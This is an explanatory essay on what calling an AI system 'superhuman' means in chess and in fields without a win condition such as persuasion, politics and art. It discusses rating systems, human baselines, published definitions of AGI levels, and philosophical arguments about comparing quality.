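# What "superhuman" means in politics, persuasion, art and other fields without a win condition

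## Why "superhuman" is clear in chess and unclear in politics, persuasion and art

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than the best humans, by a stated measure and under stated conditions. The term is clearest in games. Programs overtook the best human chess players around the end of the 1990s and the best Go players in the 2010s, and few people dispute that. People now also apply the term to persuasion, political strategy and novel writing, where it is much less clear what it means or what evidence could support it. Some writers also use it in a weaker sense, for a system that beats only the average person or most experts.

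### The chess case

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen as the highest-rated human in December 2026, at 2804, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. Carlsen also holds the record for the highest human rating, 2882, which he reached in May 2014. The chess program Stockfish was rated about 3650 in November 2026 by CCRL, a group that tests chess programs. That is about 846 points above Carlsen's December 2026 rating and 768 above his peak.

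Nobody doubts that engines are stronger than humans, but the size of the rating gap is approximate. Humans earn their ratings against humans and engines against engines, and a rating has an exact meaning only within its own pool of players.

Four features of chess make the verdict this clear. The first is that chess has a win condition, a rule that settles who won independently of anyone's opinion. Checkmate is a fact about the position on the board, and a short program can recognise it. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* describes a thought experiment in which testers in 1970 score chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade the moves. This method would have ranked programs correctly for decades but begun to fail in the late 1990s, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win. Game results kept working as a measure. They also showed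 that engines did not pull far ahead of the best humans until about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, a delay that a grandmaster at the board might have missed.

The same contest can also be repeated. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, the economist Ismail (2022) defines one player as outperforming another if the first has the higher expected payoff however many times they repeat a contest, alternating sides. They alternate because a game may favour one side, which is also why players in a chess match take the white pieces equally often. The number of repetitions needed to find the better player in practice depends on the game. Ismail suggests that 20 may be enough for a chess match between a human and a machine, and that backgammon needs more.

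Engine testers play far more than 20 games. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives a margin of error for every rating, and the margins shrink as engines play more games. In the list for Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting position, an engine with 463 games had a margin of 21 points either way, and one with 13,179 games had a margin of 6. With this many games, testers can detect quite small differences. Stockfish (2026) reported that version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 points over the previous version. Human ratings are less certain because humans play far fewer games. Carlsen, for example, lost almost 20 points at a single event in Budapest.

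Chess competition is also open to anyone. The testers on Banks's list run tournaments for amateurs' engines in the same week as matches for Stockfish, and a human who plays well enough can climb the world rankings from any starting point. So "the best human" means the winner of a very large field, not just the best person a research team managed to recruit. If a much stronger human player existed, that player would have had every reason to compete by now.

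Finally, only the result counts in chess. An engine that wins by dull manoeuvring scores the same as one that wins with a beautiful sacrifice. Players accept this when they sit down to play, which is why one number can sum up their strength.

### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Two papers from 1973 describe what is missing elsewhere. The first concerns problem solving in general. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, asked what separates a tidy problem from an untidy one. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gives six marks of a well-structured problem:

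1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way of applying it.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can represent the legal moves, and also any other moves worth considering.
4. The same kind of representation can hold whatever the solver may learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts accurately how the world will respond.
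6. All this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

A problem is ill structured to the extent that it lacks these features. Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague, and he doubted that any real problem is completely well structured. By extension, an ill-structured domain is a field in which the goals, the permitted moves or the tests of success are not fixed in advance.

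A task can be very hard to do well and still be easy to score, and chess is an example. Simon counts playing a whole game as ill structured. In principle every position has a best move, but no player can compute it, so a program has to maximise an approximate score and revise its plans when the opponent does something unexpected. Chess is still a clear case because the win condition applies to the finished game, so we can tell who is the stronger player from results, without knowing whether the fifteenth move was the best one.

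Simon argued that AI needs no new kind of mechanism to work on ill-structured problems. After four decades of further research, Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, largely supported this, with the qualification that the same principles apply differently as problems lose structure. If they are right, a lack of structure does not stop a machine from becoming extremely good at designing houses or planning campaigns. Simon's argument does not settle how anyone would find out whether a machine had become that good.

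The second paper, Rittel and Webber's *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), is about public policy. It calls the problems that planners face, such as what to do about poverty or crime, "wicked". The research wiki Libarynth reproduces the paper's list of their properties, and several are the opposite of chess's. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, no stopping rule and no well-described set of permitted operations. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and there is no immediate or ultimate test of them. Each problem is essentially unique, and each attempt is a "one-shot operation", because it leaves consequences behind and gives no chance to learn by trial and error.

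Simon placed problems on a continuum and thought a solver could move a problem along it by giving it more structure. Rittel and Webber were more pessimistic. They argued that a society whose members hold different values has no undisputed public good, and that talk of an optimal solution makes no sense "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". A researcher who wants to measure performance can always impose such qualifications by picking one goal, one audience, one deadline and one list of permitted methods. It then makes sense to ask who performs best, but the answer is for the qualified problem, and someone still has to argue that it carries over to the original one.

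### What persuasion, politics and art each lack

Persuasion is the closest of the three to chess because researchers can measure its effect, which is the average change in attitude or behaviour that a message or conversation causes compared with a control group. They can repeat the measurement with thousands of people, and some of the outcomes, such as donations and signatures, are matters of fact, as a checkmate is.

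Persuasion has no fixed contest. The goal might be to change an opinion about tax policy, or to win a charitable donation, a vote or a religious conversion. The audience might be paid volunteers with weak opinions, or people who would rather not talk at all. The word "persuasion" also leaves open whether the persuader may lie, flatter, offer money or spend six months becoming a friend, whereas the rules of chess forbid bribing an opponent. Preachers, negotiators, sales staff and campaigners don't all compete in one open championship, so it is hard to say who the best human persuader is.

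These choices can change whether a system counts as superhuman. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist Tadepalli (2026) accepts experiments in which AI systems changed people's views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but denies that the result holds outside the laboratory. Participants in an experiment have already agreed to listen, whereas a canvasser must first get people's attention, which Tadepalli regards as a large part of the work. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is superhuman, because one counts only the conversation and the other also counts getting the listener's attention.

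Election law gives each contest a win condition, usually a very precise one, but there are few contests and nobody can rerun them. The United States has held 60 presidential elections since 1788, while Stockfish 18 alone had played 6,750 games on one of the lists that Banks reported, for one minor variant of chess. Ismail's test would require two candidates to fight the same election again after exchanging parties, budgets and the state of the economy. Since they cannot, a victory reflects both the skill of the campaign and its circumstances, and one result does little to separate them.

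An AI system also cannot stand for office. It can advise a candidate or write speeches, but credit for a win is then shared among the system, the candidate and the rest of the staff.

Winning an election is also only part of politics. Officeholders have to govern, which raises the problems Rittel and Webber described, and they have to bargain, where one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Ismail notes that it is not always clear what "superhuman" would mean in games where both sides can gain, and gives the centipede game as an example. Two players take turns. On each turn, a player can stop the game and take the larger share of a pot, or continue, in which case the pot grows and the other player gets the same choice. Under standard game theory, which reasons backwards from the last turn, the best move is to stop at once. In experiments with long versions of the game, most people continue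 for a while and earn much more by doing so. In Ismail's version, a player who stops on the first move collects 2 units, while the most a player can collect in a ten-turn game is 12.

A machine that always stops the game at its first opportunity never finishes behind its opponent over a pair of games with the roles swapped. By the standard of chess it is unbeatable, but it is poor at the game if being good at it means ending with a high score. Ismail therefore adds the condition that human experts must agree that a superhuman system's play is not below average, which makes the definition depend partly on opinion again. Voters would face much the same problem in judging a legislator who never loses a negotiation because none of their negotiations end in agreement.

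Art lacks something else, an agreed criterion of success. Attempts are plentiful, since a system can write a thousand sonnets in an afternoon and almost anyone can take part. Simon's example of an ill-structured task is an architect designing a house. At the start, the architect has no definite test for a good design and no way to list the possibilities, which range from arches and geodesic domes to walls of ice or camel hide. Simon thought composing music had much in common with this, and drew on an earlier study in which a composer thought aloud while writing a fugue.

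He mentions in passing that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked and that this did not greatly trouble Wright. Keeping out the rain is a very definite test of a roof. Wright is still among the most admired architects of the twentieth century, so people who admire his houses must be weighing the leaks against other qualities, and they may weigh them differently. Prizes and competitions produce winners in art, but the winners depend on jurors' opinions, and a different jury might have chosen differently. Sales figures don't depend on a jury, but few critics would accept that the best-selling novel of the year is the best one because it sold the most.

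### Why the question matters for AI

People making predictions about AI use "superhuman" for abilities such as persuasion, where its meaning is unclear. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. Tadepalli, who quotes the post, also quotes Elon Musk's remark from October 2026 that many people, possibly including Musk himself, would fall victim to "super persuasive super intelligences".

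Altman's forecast is hard to confirm or refute because it names no audience, target or human rival. Judging by the experiments Tadepalli describes, its first half has already come true if it means text conversations with willing participants, but not if it means swinging elections, since Tadepalli finds no sign of such an effect in the 2026 American midterms. The comparison with "general intelligence" is even harder to settle because that phrase covers so many tasks.

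Vagueness about what counts as superhuman is a bigger problem for developers and regulators than for forecasters, because they may require added safeguards once a system reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. A threshold of "more persuasive than any human" is of little use if they cannot tell whether a system has crossed it. Manheim worries that where testers anchor their measurements to human performance, a system may surpass the best humans without anyone noticing, including at some dangerous abilities.

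Researchers try to measure such abilities in three main ways. In pairwise comparison, they compare competitors or pieces of work two at a time, many times, and use a formula to turn the results into ratings. In an expert panel, people who know the field rate the work independently. Outcome measures record real-world results, such as votes, donations, sales or changes in attitudes.

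## Better than which humans, at what task and under what conditions

Calling an AI system superhuman means comparing it with people, and a complete comparison has six parts: system *S* exceeds comparison group *H* at task *T*, by measure *M*, under conditions *C*, by margin *D*. Chess players seldom state all six because they already agree on them. In other fields, people often leave some of them undefined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) gives the example of "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which does not specify which humans, which tasks, or how much access and effort each side gets.

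Changing one part of the comparison can change whether an AI counts as superhuman. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), AI agents attempted the same new challenges as the human teams in a live hacking contest. The strongest agent scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the top ten human teams, so it was not superhuman. But the advanced agents needed only about a fifth of the cumulative running time, so the best of them would probably have come first if the measure *M* had been points per hour.

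The choice of *H* can matter just as much. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. *Superhuman?*, by the management professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, describes a reanalysis that put the model in the 69th percentile overall but the 48th among people who passed, slightly below their median.

Even a claim that AI is "as good as" humans depends on how large a gap we allow. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares AI agents with the ten best humans in an earlier study of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). On a seven-point scale of understanding, the leading agents averaged 5.07 against the humans' 5.50 on one task, and 5.20 against 6.70 on another. Leaving sampling error aside, the agents were as good as the humans on only the first task if we allow a gap of one point, and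 on neither task if we allow a quarter of a point.

### Published definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This makes *T* very broad and *D* large, but it specifies neither a measure nor a particular group of humans. Every reasonable choice of measure and group gives the same answer for a machine far enough ahead of humans, but the choice can change the answer for a system that may or may not be slightly better than a good speechwriter.

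*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines the human comparison group more exactly. It grades systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. It compares each system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing counts only people who are literate and fluent in English. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. The paper grades Stockfish as superhuman, but Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, which both beat champions, as only exceptional.

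A percentile requires a ranking, and Morris and colleagues do not explain where their framework's ranking comes from when there is no win condition. For example, they rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But most people are much easier to beat than 90% of skilled illustrators, and Morris and colleagues estimated the rating themselves rather than deriving it from a comparison.

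Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, has a scale that runs from "infrahuman" to "optimal". *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* defines a superhuman system as one that "always wins", which only makes sense where somebody can win. The next level, "efficient", seems to avoid this requirement. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. The model is the stock market, where share prices are often wrong but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction. An agent's strategy is efficient if you can't think of a plan that would serve the agent's preferences better.

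This suggests a test that does not need a human score. Experts propose changes to the system's work, and if their advice never improves it, the system is efficient relative to them. Arbital tentatively dates this point in chess to around 2016, when teams of humans and computers were starting to lose to computers alone.

The word "improves" needs a measure too. If an editor wants to cut the second chapter of a machine's novel, somebody has to decide whether the shorter book is better. The reference to the agent's own preferences adds another difficulty, because a campaign adviser that recommends an unpopular policy may have made a mistake or may be pursuing something other than votes. A commenter on the Arbital page also objected that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects of AI but necessary for almost none of them. A system can be very useful or very dangerous while still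 making some errors that people can predict.

Definitions also differ on how large the margin over humans must be. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, calls a system weakly superhuman if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and strongly superhuman if it beats all humans by a significant margin. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) measures the margin by dividing the average difference in quality between the AI system and a group of experts by the standard error of that difference, and requires a result of at least, for example, 2.

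This formula measures how sure we can be that a gap exists, not how big it is. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Suppose a system's average lead is a tenth of the standard deviation of its lead across tasks. With 100 tasks it scores 0.1 × √100 = 1 and fails, but with 400 tasks the same system scores 0.1 × √400 = 2 and passes. A claim that a system is *far* better than humans needs a margin in units that matter to someone, such as votes or percentage points of attitude change.

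### Choosing the humans

The average person is the easiest standard to beat. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a slightly higher one, "a well-educated adult". Mollick uses "superhuman" in the weaker sense, to mean better than most humans, or even most experts.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that "average human" often means whichever people were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers. It proposes scales anchored to the whole world population, using a language model to extrapolate from the people who took a test to everyone else. The level of a task is −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the share of humanity that would succeed at it. With *B* = 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task and one in 100 can do a level 2 task. The top level is 5, which one person in 100,000 can reach. That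 is about 80,000 people alive today, so a system could reach the top level and still be worse than thousands of people.

The median professional is often the right comparison for a practical decision. A campaign considering replacing its speechwriters with an AI system needs to know how the system compares with the writers it could otherwise hire, who are rarely the best in the world.

To be "superhuman" in the full sense, a system has to beat the best living person, but outside chess, testers can usually compare it only with the best person they recruited. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) considers requiring a system to match the highest human score in a sample, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A sample's maximum also depends on its size, because adding people can raise it but never lower it. The paper therefore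 suggests reporting the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms, and warns that even the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

"Best ever" is an even stricter standard. A program that entered human chess tournaments and earned a rating of 2850 would be rated above every player on the December 2026 list but below Carlsen in 2014. Literature at least allows comparison with dead writers, since a reader can put a new sonnet next to one by Keats. The text of a great speech may also survive, but nobody can now measure its effect on the original crowd.

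Many achievements in politics and the arts are the work of teams. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a very large team as its bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could win any contest by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Nobody could stage this contest, so it explains what ASI means but doesn't provide a way to test for it.

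If *H* can be an organisation, *S* can be a large number of copies of one system. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that just automating current human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could produce results beyond what humans accomplish. A system no better than a competent canvasser in any single conversation might still persuade more people than any human organisation could, by holding a million conversations at once. Whether to call it superhuman depends on whether *T* is a single conversation or the whole campaign.

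### How testers build a human baseline

A human baseline is the score people get on a test that AI systems also take. Around 2020, systems passed the baselines on several well-known tests of language understanding, and many researchers called those systems superhuman. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) examined where those baselines came from, focusing mainly on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, and SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension on passages from Wikipedia. By then, the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's leaderboard and 30th on SQuAD 2.0's.

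On almost all the SuperGLUE tasks, machines answered every test item, while humans answered only a sample. People judged 300 of 1,400 items on a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On each of six other tasks they judged 100 items, which in one case was 3% of the test.

Pay was often poor. Crowd workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Those on SQuAD's first version earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage called shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer was that it is bad to wash your hair with it. A careful human who answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, while a machine can learn the quirks of a faulty answer key from training examples.

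The human baseline also differed from task to task. On the word-meaning task it was the average score of individual workers, while on most of the others it was based on a majority vote among several people, which usually cancels out some individual mistakes.

Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but that without a proper comparison nobody could claim humans were still better either. They recommended training and motivating the human participants, paying them more, and publishing their individual answers so that others could recalculate the baseline. The language models of that period are now obsolete, but the faults in method have persisted. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that again found small convenience samples, mismatched test items and missing estimates of uncertainty.

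Newer guidance is meant to prevent this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires developers who use a human baseline to report the number of participants, their qualifications and any recruitment likely to bias the sample. Burnell and colleagues want the humans and the models to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

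*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, used a careful human baseline. It recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing and time budgets, and only the best attempt counted. The combined results may therefore be stronger than any one expert's, but they represent only the experts who agreed to take part.

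### Opponents who look for weaknesses

A system can beat the best humans in ordinary play and lose to a much weaker opponent that exploits its flaws. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. That program found a tactic involving a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. The tactic worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to use it without a computer and won convincingly against several programs that are stronger than any human in normal play.

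KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), this made attacks harder but did not stop them. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After further repairs, a new attacker still won 56% against the May 2024 version, with KataGo set to search at length on every move.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) asks whether a chess program is good at chess if it could defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur. Burden defines a task as a set of instances, such as games against particular opponents, and a distribution of how often each one comes up. Average performance depends on that distribution. Suppose a program beats a certain opponent in 95% of games and the best human beats the same opponent in 90%. The program is better on average, but if its losses all come from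 one type of position, an opponent who learns how to reach that position can win almost every time.

A comment on the LessWrong post *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"* suggests reporting both the highest-ranked person the system beats more than 40% of the time and the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. For KataGo, the first would be a champion and the second might be an amateur using the right tactic.

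Human champions have never faced an equivalent search. Nobody can play millions of games against a Go professional to find a blind spot, and a professional who lost to a strange tactic would probably be ready for it the next day. The Go results still show that success in normal play is weak evidence about performance against a determined opponent. This is a serious limitation in politics, where rival campaigns actively look for weaknesses. It matters less for a novel, because most readers are not trying to exploit its flaws.

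### Time, tools and money

A human and an AI system given equal time may still use different amounts of other resources. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) recommends that comparisons of human and AI workflows also account for the number of workers, software licences, computing time, tokens (the units of text a model processes) and human attention. If an AI system needs an expert to check every draft, it uses that expert's time, even if the final score is credited entirely to the system. Comparisons can count speed as an advantage or control for it. For example, a persuasion experiment might let an AI system reply at once or limit it to human typing speed.

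The comparison also depends on which tools the humans can use, especially now that those tools include AI. Morris and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should be compared with a person driving with modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the two people who provided the baseline could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the competing agent. The agent trailed the better of the two human attempts on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead. This comparison shows whether a human can still add something to the model's work, which makes it closer to Arbital's test of efficiency. It provides little evidence about whether the model beats an unaided person. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same AI coder as the systems but banned AI help with designing experiments and interpreting results, the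 skills it was meant to measure.

Cost is the hardest condition to deal with. A system might write better campaign speeches than every living speechwriter, by a measure that all sides accept, but cost $5 million when the best writer charges $5,000 for a speech. The system is superhuman by the definition used here, provided the claim states that cost was unlimited. With equal budgets the answer is less clear, because the human side could spend $5 million hiring the ten best writers for months and trying out hundreds of drafts on test audiences. *H* would then be an organisation. It may beat the system if drafting and testing improve speeches a lot, but the extra money may help very little if a great speech depends mostly on one person's rare talent.

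A campaign with an ordinary budget can ignore such a system, but a government worried about what a rich adversary could do with one decisive speech cannot. The price will also probably fall. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate a thousandfold difference disappears in about five years, since 4<sup>5</sup> is 1,024. They also cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen thirteenfold a year on average, which would close the gap in less than three years. They expect that in competitive settings both sides will spend some of the savings on heavier use, so a campaign that can afford only last year's system may still face an opponent with a better one.

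## Whether there can be a "better" where quality has many dimensions

One novel can be more original than another but less well made, and one government can be fairer than another but less efficient. A sceptic might conclude that nothing could be superhuman at writing novels or at governing. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can be superhuman at something only if there is an ordering of performances from worse to better.
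2. In art and politics, competent people order performances differently, and no fact settles who is right.
3. So the word "superhuman" has no meaning in art and politics.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar argument about intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly infers that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

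Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They imagine dividing thinking into types of task, weighting each type and combining a system's results into one score. One such model might give the system 3.56, but there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

### Comparing without a single scale

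Even when quality has many dimensions, one thing can be better than another overall. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball as an example. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the reply's author at all of these, and is therefore a better centre fielder, regardless of how much throwing matters compared with hitting.

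A partial ordering ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Suppose critics score writers for originality and craft. An AI system gets 9 for originality and 6 for craft, and a human gets 5 for each. The AI scores higher on both, so its total is higher under any weighting. Against a human with 7 for originality and 8 for craft, the result depends on the weights. If originality gets a share *w* of the weight and craft gets the rest, the AI's total is 9*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + 3*w*, and the human's is 7*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − *w*. The AI's total is higher only if *w* is more than one half.

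To be superhuman, the AI has to beat every human on the same weighting. Suppose another human writer scores 10 for originality and 2 for craft. That writer's total is 2 + 8*w*, which is lower than the AI's only if *w* is less than 0.8. The AI is then the best writer only for people who give originality between 50% and 80% of the weight.

A system can therefore be superhuman on every reasonable weighting, on some of them, or on none. People can accept a claim of superiority on every reasonable weighting without agreeing about what matters most. If the claim holds only on some weightings, whoever makes it has to state the weights as part of the measure. A system can also fall short on every weighting even if no one person beats it on both dimensions. For example, an AI might score 5 for originality and 5 for craft, while one specialist scores 10 and 2 and another scores 2 and 10. The AI beats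 the first specialist at craft and the second at originality, but whatever the weights, at least one specialist has a weighted average of 6 or more, compared with the AI's 5.

People can disagree about what counts as "reasonable". Most would ignore a critic who cared only about punctuation, but they may disagree about less extreme cases. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar judgment when they accept that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". So they think some comparisons are safe even though any single score would be arbitrary.

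A weighted sum is only one way to combine the scores. If we multiply them instead, the human with 7 and 8 beats the AI with 9 and 6, by 56 to 54. The human also wins if we judge each writer by their lower score. But the AI still beats the human with 5 and 5 under both rules. When one side leads on every dimension, critics only need to agree on who is ahead on each one, not on how large a difference in originality a point represents.

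Judges do have to agree on the list of dimensions. A commenter on the CITP post objected that we know which skills make up playing centre field but may not understand the components of intelligence as well. In art, a critic who concedes that a machine leads on every listed dimension can add one on which no machine could lead, such as whether the work expresses a human life. That is a legitimate concern, but it is about the work's origin, so a system could still be superhuman at producing texts.

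### All-rounders and specialists

Weighted totals can also mislead when the AI wins. Suppose the AI scores 9 for both originality and craft, while one human scores 10 for originality and 2 for craft, and another scores the reverse. With equal weights, the AI's total is 9 and each human's is 6. A human overtakes the AI only if their stronger quality gets more than seven eighths of the weight. Yet the AI is best at neither quality, so someone who hears that it is a superhuman writer and expects the most original book ever written will be disappointed.

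A decathlon champion would usually lose to specialists in each of the ten events. The title still has a clear meaning because the decathlon, unlike art, has official tables that convert times and distances into points.

The gap between an all-rounder and a pair of specialists also depends on whether people can divide the work. A campaign can hire one person to write its policy papers and another to write its jokes. But a sonnet has to be original and well made in the same 14 lines, so an original poet and a technically skilled one may not be able to combine their strengths.

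Kelly argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind cannot do everything as well as specialised ones can. This is plausible for a single poem, which can hardly be both spare and ornate, but less convincing for a system that can write a spare poem for one reader and an ornate one for another. The sceptic's first premise requires an ordering of individual performances, but "superhuman" describes the system that produces them. If a system's spare poems beat those of the sparest human poets, its ornate poems beat those of the most ornate, and the same holds for every mixture in between, then it is superhuman on every weighting, even though no single poem it writes is the best on all of them.

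Ismail defines superhuman general AI without assigning weights to different games. The system must play at an acceptable standard, outperform a representative human in at least one game, and be outperformed in none. CITP expects machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions, so they may lead on most dimensions for a long time without meeting a condition as strict as Ismail's.

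### Whether good judges can settle the matter

The second premise combines two claims, that competent people disagree and that no fact settles their disagreements. Researchers can measure how much professionals disagree. Philosophers have long debated whether anything could settle such disagreements, and David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* is the best-known attempt to show that something could.

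Hume starts with the sceptic's argument that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people can have a thousand different feelings about a poem without any of them being mistaken. He replies that we treat all tastes as equal only when the works are close in quality. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet of the seventeenth century, as the equal of John Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

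For closer cases, Hume takes the joint verdict of qualified judges as the true standard of taste. These judges need good sense, delicate perception, practice in the art, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and both think it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The onlookers laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume treats time as another check, because fashion and envy fade. Readers in Paris and London still admired Homer two thousand years after readers in Athens and Rome did.

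This risks being circular. Hume asks where such critics are and how we can tell them from pretenders, and answers that this is a question of fact. But he also writes that the best way to confirm someone's delicacy of taste is to test it against works that many nations and ages have agreed are good. We would then need good works to identify the judges and good judges to identify the works. We can avoid this problem with Homer, whose work has stood the test of time, but not with a novel that a machine finished last week. Nor can we check a critic's verdict on a novel physically, as emptying the barrel and finding the key confirmed the wine tasters' verdicts.

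Judgments of quality can also reverse over time. Hume's other example of an absurd comparison was between John Bunyan and Joseph Addison, an essayist he thought far superior. Today Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* probably has many more readers than Addison's essays.

It is also unclear whether Hume's judges discover which work is better, as the wine tasters discovered the leather in the wine, or whether their verdict makes it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that his archaic terminology invites conflicting readings.

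Hume admits that even good judges will sometimes differ because of temperament or the customs of their time and country, without either being at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50. So his theory also gives a partial ordering, with Milton above Ogilby but no fixed order between Ovid and Horace. If he is right, the second premise is false for large differences and often true for small ones. A system that has only just caught up with the best human novelists will differ from them by a small amount, so it may not be possible to rank it above them.

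### Disputes that nobody can win

W. B. Gallie thought that some disagreements would continue however good the judges were. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no scores or official judges. One team relies on speed and another on accuracy, while others might favour height, swerve or spin. The team with the largest and loudest group of supporters is in effect the champion, but every other team's supporters insist that their own side plays best. The supporters disagree about what good bowling is as well as about who bowls best.

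Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if using it properly involves endless disputes of this kind. People use such a concept to praise a complex achievement whose parts they can rank differently in importance, and what counts as achievement can change unpredictably. They also know that others use the concept differently. Art is one of his examples. Some critics emphasise the work itself, and others the audience's response, the artist's aim, the tradition, or communication between artist and audience. Gallie thinks no general principle can decide between them.

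That supports the sceptic's second premise, but Gallie rejects the conclusion. He describes a wavering supporter who changes sides after seeing a rival team perform especially well. Loyal supporters of the old team don't switch, but they recognise that the performance counts in the rival's favour and that their own team now has to respond. So evidence and argument can have force in a dispute they will never end, and all sides understand the meaning of "champions" well enough to argue about it.

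A critic could reply that a team trying to bowl fast and a team trying to bowl straight are playing different games, and only seem to disagree because they use one word for two things. Gallie answers that the teams share a concept if their styles all derive from an earlier team or tradition whose authority they all accept. He concedes that this condition does not apply straightforwardly to art, which has many independent traditions.

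But the sceptic is no better off if the critic is right, because "Who bowls best?" then becomes separate questions about speed and accuracy, which have answers. If Gallie is right, it remains one question that is meaningful but permanently disputed. Either way, if a machine bowled faster, straighter and with more spin than any human, its opponents would have little to argue about unless they came to value something new.

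### Neither better, worse nor equal

The sceptic's argument also relies on the common assumption that two things can be compared only if one is better than the other or they are equally good. On that assumption, if Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, nor exactly as creative, we can't compare them. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that they may instead be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

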